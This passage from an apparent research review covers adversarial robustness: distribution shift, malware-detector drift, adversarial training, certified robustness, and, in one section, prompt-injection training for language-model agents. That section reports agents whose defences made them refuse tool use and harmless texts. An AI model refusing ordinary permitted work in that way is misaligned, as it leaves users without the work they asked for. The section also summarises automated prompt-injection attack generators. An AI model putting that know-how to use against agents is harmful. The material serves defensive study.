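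Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the drop had come from developers tuning their models to the old test pictures over many years, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost to its original level. A difference they had tried to avoid had therefore lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

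The losses were also predictable. On ImageNet, they followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For a network with 78.3% on the old pictures, the line predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in many other tests, using more than 3,000 models. Some of the tests came from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). After stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, they often found an almost perfect line. In the table, a fit of 1 means that accuracy before the shift exactly predicts accuracy after it.

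| Test | What changes | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New pictures, collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (WILDS), models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (WILDS), models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| Tumour tissue (WILDS) | A new hospital | No clear line |

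In experiments on CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the training settings or adding more data from the same source moved a model along the line relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it, but not above that line. Models with better ordinary accuracy therefore did better after a shift, but they still lost accuracy. A developer also can't know where the line lies without some labelled examples from the shifted data.

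The tumour test shows that ordinary accuracy can be badly misleading. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from the new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the usual relationship between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on changed ones.

### Models trained on the web

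Most of these results concern models trained on a single collection of labelled pictures. Developers now often start from models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) lists a small version of CLIP as 66.7% accurate on ImageNet and 60.9% accurate on the pictures collected by Recht and colleagues. The 2019 line predicts 53.9% on the new pictures for an older model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If both papers used the same version of the new test set, CLIP lost about half as much accuracy as the older model would have.

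*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes two other tests that researchers still use, and CLIP did much worse on both. It scored 47.8% on ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs that ImageNet-trained models often misclassify, and 46.1% on sketches. Developers can improve these scores by adjusting the model while it is in use. One such method raised the scores to 71.2% on ImageNet-A but only 54.3% on sketches.

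Models also still struggle with damaged pictures. In *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026), the best method on ImageNet-C reached 54.3% accuracy at the mildest level of damage and 33.4% at the most severe. *CLIMP* (2026) reports that the best model trained on a smaller web collection averaged 35.2% accuracy across five variants of ImageNet.

Models of this size are therefore far from saturating the old tests, but they are small by current standards, so their scores don't show whether the largest models have done so. High scores would also be hard to interpret, because a model trained on much of the web has probably seen many sketches and damaged photographs, and perhaps some of the test pictures. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) identifies medical images, charts and screenshots as a greater concern for such models, whose performance on them may drop sharply.

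ImageNet-C can also make models look more fragile than they are. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who object that the test treats every picture as the model's first encounter with a kind of damage. A camera in fog takes many foggy pictures, and a system could adapt to them.

### Malware, where the change is partly hostile

The apps that malware detectors must classify change over time because ordinary developers adopt new operating-system features and malware writers produce new programs, some designed to avoid detection. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how quickly detectors become outdated, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

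They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught). A perfect detector scores 1. The table compares two well-known detectors under different ways of dividing the apps between training and testing.

| How the apps were divided | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with all dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
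| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training set. The detector then recognises the other members in the test, but in real use it also encounters families that did not exist when it was trained. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can score well just by recognising recent Android features.

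The share of malware in the test matters just as much. MaMaDroid's developers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on a set of apps that was 86% malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on apps from 2014, 90% of them malicious. It scored 0.96 on later apps when 90% were malicious, but 0.30 when 10% were.

A malware detector's precision can fall when malware becomes rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware but also flags 30% of harmless apps. If 900 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 810 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so its precision is 96%. If only 100 are malicious, it raises 90 correct alarms and 270 false ones, and its precision is 25%.

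Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic. MaMaDroid had the best published scores, but under these conditions a deep-learning detector had the highest average over the two test years, 0.64, although DREBIN did better in the first few months.

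The apps are now about ten years old, and the study doesn't separate deliberate evasion from ordinary change. It also left out apps that only a few antivirus programs had flagged. These made up about 13% of the larger collection, and a real detector would have to judge them too. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

### Predictive features that are easily changed

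Why does a small difference in the input matter so much? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer but that an attacker can easily reverse. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and a feature f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

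average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change to each picture. Training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. People may not notice the non-robust ones at all.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures with labels that looked wrong:

1. They took a picture, for example of a dog, and chose another class at random, such as "cat".
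2. They changed the picture slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", though a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network only on pictures made in this way, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. A person would have considered every cat picture in its training data mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the small changes contained patterns that real cats share.

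In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way became fairly robust. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between models, since different models learn many of the same non-robust features.

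Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the altered pictures might also contain faint traces of features that people can see. He attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. These traces can't explain the whole effect, because Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version where each class always received the same wrong label. If all dogs are labelled "cat", the network learns to link visible features of dogs to the wrong answer, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 43.7%.

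In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a working classifier on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled. He regards the original result as a special case of learning from a model's errors. His experiment makes it less certain that the small changes explain that result, since a model's wrong labels can pass on some of what it has learned.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples exist, and note that a network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one model. Non-robust features therefore explain only some adversarial examples, and removing those features from the data would not make a model secure.

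The same account could explain failures without an attacker, because a pattern that predicts the answer in one hospital's images may be missing from another's. But the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues tested only small, deliberate changes.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the fact that models misclassify some pictures with random noise. For a linear model, the rate of these errors determines exactly how close the nearest error is to the original picture:

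distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise on each input value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is about 0.23 (0.1 × 2.33) from the original input. A small colour picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 (0.1 × √3,072) from the original. An error rate of 1% under heavy noise therefore guarantees an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

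Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still worked for them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's prediction. They argue that, given how networks handle noise, it is unsurprising that adversarial examples are so close to the original pictures.

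They also give a mathematical result that holds for any model. If a model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within the distance given by the formula from some error. The result applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original picture.

The formula also shows why resistance to noise gives so little protection against an attacker. If a developer cuts the error rate under noise ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, the attacker's distance to the nearest error only roughly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48.

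Ford and colleagues found one clear exception in Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks but did no better than an ordinary model under noise. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared ordinary test errors with adversarial ones on an artificial task where they knew every correct answer. Ordinary errors mostly lay close to the true boundary between classes, where people would also find the pictures difficult. Adversarial errors lay almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers limited the attacker to pictures that the task itself could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and training with random noise had a similar effect. Ordinary test pictures therefore reveal little about adversarial errors, though noisy ones may reveal more.

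Measuring accuracy under random noise is an easy way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had only masked the gradient, and none of them improved accuracy under noise. The defences' developers could have noticed the problem without designing an adaptive attack.

### Consequences for defenders

A defender who treats unusual inputs as attacks will also stop many honest users. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary inputs and 100 attacks a day, and an alarm catches 99 of the attacks but also flags 1% of the ordinary inputs. That makes 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If a new phone camera raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, only about one alarm in 500 is real. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper on detecting when vision-language models are wrong, reports leading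 results on Recht and colleagues' pictures and on ImageNet-C, but finds that this kind of method is limited under the larger shift in ImageNet-A.

Retraining on recent inputs helps a model keep up, but some of those inputs may come from attackers. Anyone who can submit apps to a malware detector can try to poison its next training set, and more frequent retraining gives them more opportunities and leaves less time to check the data. Frequent retraining also relies on less settled labels. Earlier work cited by Pendlebury and colleagues found that antivirus verdicts on apps take about a year to become stable, so a developer who retrains every month must use many labels that may still change. Waiting a year for stable labels would leave the detector out of date.

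Protection against one kind of change can also make a model worse at handling another. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures with random noise and compared it with an ordinary one, averaging accuracy over the five levels of damage:

| Damage | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
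| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low or high contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Even the gain on noise was fragile. At the most severe noise level, the network trained with noise classified 57% of pictures correctly, but only 10% after they were saved as compressed files, a change people could hardly see. Adversarial training had similar side effects. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures, but under the most severe change in contrast it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

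A defence that fails against attackers may still help with ordinary changes to inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, and found that it made a network's answers considerably more stable under changes such as noise, blur and small movements of the picture.

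## What does training on attacks achieve, and at what cost?

Adversarial training is the best-known defence to have survived re-testing. It makes image classifiers much harder to fool, though they remain far from secure. It can also require much more computation and greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

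minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ]

The attacker's inner problem is to find the largest loss, and the developer's outer problem is to find parameters θ that keep this largest loss small on average.

Adversarial training tends to make a linear model rely on fewer, stronger signals. Suppose one input typically favours the right class by 0.005, and an attacker can change it by 0.01. A weight of 0.1 on this input adds 0.0005 to the right class's score on average but lets the attacker subtract 0.001, so adversarial training tends to shrink the weight. If the input instead favours the right class by 0.02, the same weight adds 0.002, which is more than the attacker can subtract, so it is worth keeping.

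For a deep network, the inner problem has no such simple answer, and the training program has to search. With a bound of 8/255, one training step might go as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of pictures and adds a small random change to each, within the bound.
2. It attacks each picture with seven steps of projected gradient descent, moving each pixel by 2/255 at a time.
3. It computes the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels, and updates the parameters to lower it.

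The program can't reuse these attacks later, because the model they were aimed at has changed.

Ordinary training computes one gradient for each picture in a training step. Training with seven attack steps computes eight, so it takes up to eight times as much computation. The actual figure is somewhat lower because the attack steps don't need the gradient for the parameters. Ten attack steps are now common, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation at nine times that of ordinary training.

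Using a single attack step would save most of this computation, but it can cause "catastrophic overfitting", in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest fast method it identified collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45%. The only better method in the comparison used several attack steps and required several times as much computation.

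Multi-step training can also go on for too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. In one of its experiments, accuracy under attack dropped from 46.7% to 39.9% while ordinary accuracy barely moved, so a developer who watched only ordinary accuracy would have missed the decline.

### Seven years of progress on CIFAR-10

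The table shows some of the results that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Year | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
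| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures under attack, even though the pictures are tiny and belong to only ten classes. In April 2026, the list had no entries from after 2024. One model, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%.

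Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would close the gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, their main formula is:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same, so it sets a ceiling on robust accuracy, which the researchers estimate at about 90%.

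The formula indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size with the same amount of computation, and it scored about one percentage point higher. The formula's predictions for much larger models are less certain. They estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their record model used a little over 10^21, so the estimate extrapolates to many millions of times the computation used in the experiments.

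They then examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model had misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered pictures. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, the three averaged 90.46% overall, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

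This supports Fort's complaint that the standard test sometimes marks a model wrong for giving the answer people would give. But the sample was very small, just three researchers who worked on the project, and invalid pictures explain only about a quarter of the model's errors under attack.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the remaining errors. The researchers altered images of random noise until a network assigned at least 90% confidence to a particular class, such as cats. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. If the images a network classifies as cats fill almost the whole space, some of them will lie close to any picture of a dog. Across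 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, but even the most robust network's classes had far more dimensions than real photographs. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*VanillaBench* compares robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The last column of the table below gives the result of the break-even calculation from the section on testing, assuming that the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong.

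| Dataset and bound | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Share of attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.59 points | 53.44% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.47 points | 32.12% | 35% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.52 points | 46.69% | 15% |

On CIFAR-100, the average robust model makes fewer mistakes overall than a standard model only if attackers supply more than a third of the pictures. In about half of the comparisons, the standard model's design is only similar to the robust model's, because no figure was available for the exact design. Many robust models also had extra training data, so robustness may reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than these comparisons show. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests adversarial training may be most relevant to models for security applications, because it can harm performance on other data.

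*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which this loss is unavoidable. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the correct class in, say, 95% of cases. Another 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time.

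If an attacker changes every feature by 0.06, each weak feature averages 0.03 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that uses their average is almost always wrong. The attacker can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can maximise both ordinary and robust accuracy here. Any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

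TRADES lets developers choose a point between the two goals. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They divided a model's errors under attack into pictures it already gets wrong and pictures that it classifies correctly until someone alters them. The TRADES model in the table above makes 15.08% of the first kind and 31.84% of the second, which add up to its total error of 46.92%. The method trains on:

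loss on the original picture + β × largest difference between the model's outputs on the original and on an altered version

A larger β favours stable answers over correct ones. Bartoldson and colleagues used a β of 5. Researchers are still looking for better compromises, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine others by averaging ordinary and robust accuracy. That average weights the two equally, which suits a system where half of all inputs are attacks, and such systems must be rare.

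Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures differ from the artificial task. They compared pictures from different classes by the pixel that differed most. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differed by about 0.2 in that pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than six times the usual bound. Changes within the bound therefore can't make two pictures from different classes identical. They proved that when classes are separated in this way, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within the bound. They blamed the observed loss of accuracy on training methods.

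Both results can be true, because they make different assumptions about the data. Yang and colleagues show that real datasets don't force the trade-off, but their proof that a good classifier exists doesn't give developers a way to find it from a limited set of pictures. Robust training can also need far more data than ordinary training, as a theorem in the next section shows. The invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found also complicate the argument by Yang and colleagues, because an altered horse can look like another animal to people even if no photograph of that animal in the dataset is close to the altered picture.

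In practice, the trade-off has become milder. The 2024 model in the first table beats Mądry and colleagues' model by 6.5 points of ordinary accuracy and almost 30 points of robust accuracy. Another entry on RobustBench, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy. Both models still fall short of the best ordinary models, which reach 99.50% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

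### Attacks that training did not include

A model trained against one kind of change may have little protection against another. Researchers usually limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255, but sometimes they instead limit the overall distance between two pictures (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). With an overall limit of 0.5, an attacker could change a single value by 127/255, almost sixteen times the usual bound. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 would break that limit, because the distance would be 1.74. Training within either limit therefore leaves out many changes that the other allows.

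Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, report that Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits resisted small changes to every pixel but was highly vulnerable to changes that were small by other measures of distance. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained with part of ImageNet. Protection against one type didn't always help against another, and sometimes made the network more vulnerable to it.

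The strength of the attack used in training matters as well as its type. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained language models of different sizes to classify text such as spam, and attacked them during training. The target was to reduce a strong attack's success rate to 10% without losing more than two points of accuracy on unattacked text. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach this target, though each round of training took more compute. No model reached it when trained against a weaker attack that uses random pieces of text.

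### Agents that lose the ability to do their job

Developers also train language-model agents to resist prompt injection. They can't change text by tiny amounts and keep the change within a set limit, as they can with an image, so they usually collect a set of attacks first. In supervised training, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the user's task and earns a reward only if it finishes without carrying out the injected task.

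*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested three defences of this kind on 97 everyday agent tasks, such as finding a file. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the researchers sometimes inserted harmless, attack-like phrases into the material the agents read.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
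| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Many agents failed at the first step, before they had read any outside material. StruQ mostly led to malformed commands, and SecAlign to refusals to use the tools provided. Li and Zhao argue that the agents had learned to react to superficial patterns, and that an early failure repeats until the agent reaches its ten-step limit.

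That describes Mistral with SecAlign well, but not Llama with StruQ, which failed at the first step on 75 tasks but left only 19 unfinished, so it must have recovered on at least 56. Meta SecAlign, a later defence, barely reduced performance, although Li and Zhao compared it with a slightly older undefended model. The models were also small. The results therefore show that this kind of training can ruin an agent, but not that it always does.

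Li and Zhao also report that the defences made models less secure. Their main results come from 350 samples, 289 of them attacks, although their summary mentions 1,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 3 refused 82.7% of the attacks without a defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. With StruQ, it also refused 70.5% of harmless technical texts. These false refusals are a serious fault, but refusal rates are a poor measure of protection against prompt injection, because a good agent should ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the user's task.

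### More attacks, but not more kinds of attack

A larger set of training attacks doesn't necessarily give better protection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two programs that learn to write prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

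The researchers trained agents on each set and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best, and includes a third program that the researchers built themselves.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
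| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger sets gave weaker protection in three of the four comparisons. He and colleagues think this is because both older programs kept reusing a few successful techniques in different words. The programs' checks to encourage variety measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their program could pass such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

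To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. They then scored how fully this list explained an unfamiliar set of attacks, from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's soon stopped improving. PIPETTE's attack program earns an extra reward for novelty:

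extra reward = 1 − (share of the attack that known techniques explain), if the attack succeeds

A reworded attack gets no extra credit if known techniques explain it completely, and 0.8 if they explain only 20% of it. The program's score rose to about 0.60.

The evidence only weakly supports this explanation. With 40 tasks, the largest gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks each. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. PIPETTE's set for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, so a large set does no harm in itself. A cleaner test would compare sets of equal size that differed only in variety.

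Other results suggest that protection can carry over to new phrasings. In *ToolHazard* (2026), training on three of six ways to present an injection reduced the attack success rate from 37.19% to 26.92%, close to the 25.45% achieved with all six. The agent also became better at ordinary tasks, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked.

Training against attackers that adapt has also brought mixed results. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) attacked a web agent during tasks it had completed when it was not being attacked. The agent failed 40–46% of these tasks before training and 31–39% afterwards, depending on the attacker.

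He and colleagues report much lower figures for their complete system, which also changes how the agent trains. Their training program calculates how likely each piece of the agent's output would be under two hints, one to ignore the injected instruction and one to follow it. It rewards the pieces that are more likely under the first hint. The agent can therefore learn which part of its response went wrong, instead of learning to give up whenever a text looks suspicious. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before training, 64.95% after this training, and 49.48% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks instead.

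PIPETTE kept the attack success rate at or below 10% on all three models tested, even when attackers could revise an injection about 250 times. Without it, attacks on one of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, had succeeded on 92.5% of the tasks. The attackers learned from the agents' responses, but they used a small language model and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. A later section describes how other trained defences fared against attacks designed to break them.

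## What can be proved about defences, and what limits are proved?

An adversarially trained model that does well in tests might still fail against a stronger attack. Certified robustness removes that doubt for individual inputs, with a proof that no change to the input within a stated bound alters the model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof.

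Exact methods either find a harmful change or prove that none exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons. Conservative methods can handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify a safe input.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest conservative methods. It starts with the lowest and highest that an attacker could make each input value, then calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on every neuron's output.

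Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two neurons, A and B, that output zero when their sum is negative:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = B − A

A positive score means "stop sign". Without an attack, A is 0.2, B is 0.5 and the score is 0.3. If the attacker may change each input by 0.05, the program calculates as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45.
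2. A is at least 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 and at most 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.
3. B is at least 0.55 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.4 and at most 0.65 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.6.
4. The score is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so every allowed input is still a stop sign.

If the attacker may change each input by 0.1, A can reach 0.4 and B can fall to 0.3. The program's lowest score is then −0.1, so it can't certify the input, even though the input is safe. In this range x₁ cancels out of B − A, leaving 2x₂ − 0.5, which is always at least 0.1. The program's score is too low because it combined the highest A, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, with the lowest B, which requires x₁ to be 0.5.

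In a deep network, this kind of slack builds up from layer to layer. Developers can use tighter bounds that track how neurons depend on each other, but these take more computation. Developers can also train the network to keep its ranges narrow, though Cohen and colleagues note that one leading method for this left many weights at exactly zero. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) still consider methods that pass bounds through the layers infeasible for complex models or high-dimensional data.

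### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer stays the same for every change smaller than:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise added to each input value, and p is the probability, which must be above one half, that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts p into a number of standard deviations. The radius limits the overall distance between the original and altered pictures, not the change to each pixel. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

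Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance from an input to a linear model's nearest error. A change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof shows that, among all classifiers with the same p, a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to the change loses the most votes, so the formula also works as a guarantee for any other classifier. If the change has size d, the linear classifier's share of votes for the winning answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.5 reduces that share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%.

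The guarantee depends on the classifier only through p, so developers can apply it to any model without modification (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and 100,000 more to find a cautious lower estimate of p, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Estimating p from samples limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower estimate of p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. More noise also raises the limit, but makes the pictures harder to classify.

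### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and its cost

Lecuyer and colleagues trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 16% at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% by training a network on noisy pictures and using their tighter formula. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71.1% without training anything. They removed the noise from each noisy copy of a picture with an existing diffusion model and passed the result to an existing classifier. Removing the noise in one step worked better than the usual many small steps, probably because each further step adds new noise and destroys information about the picture.

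| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Ordinary accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2022 | Ordinary accuracy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

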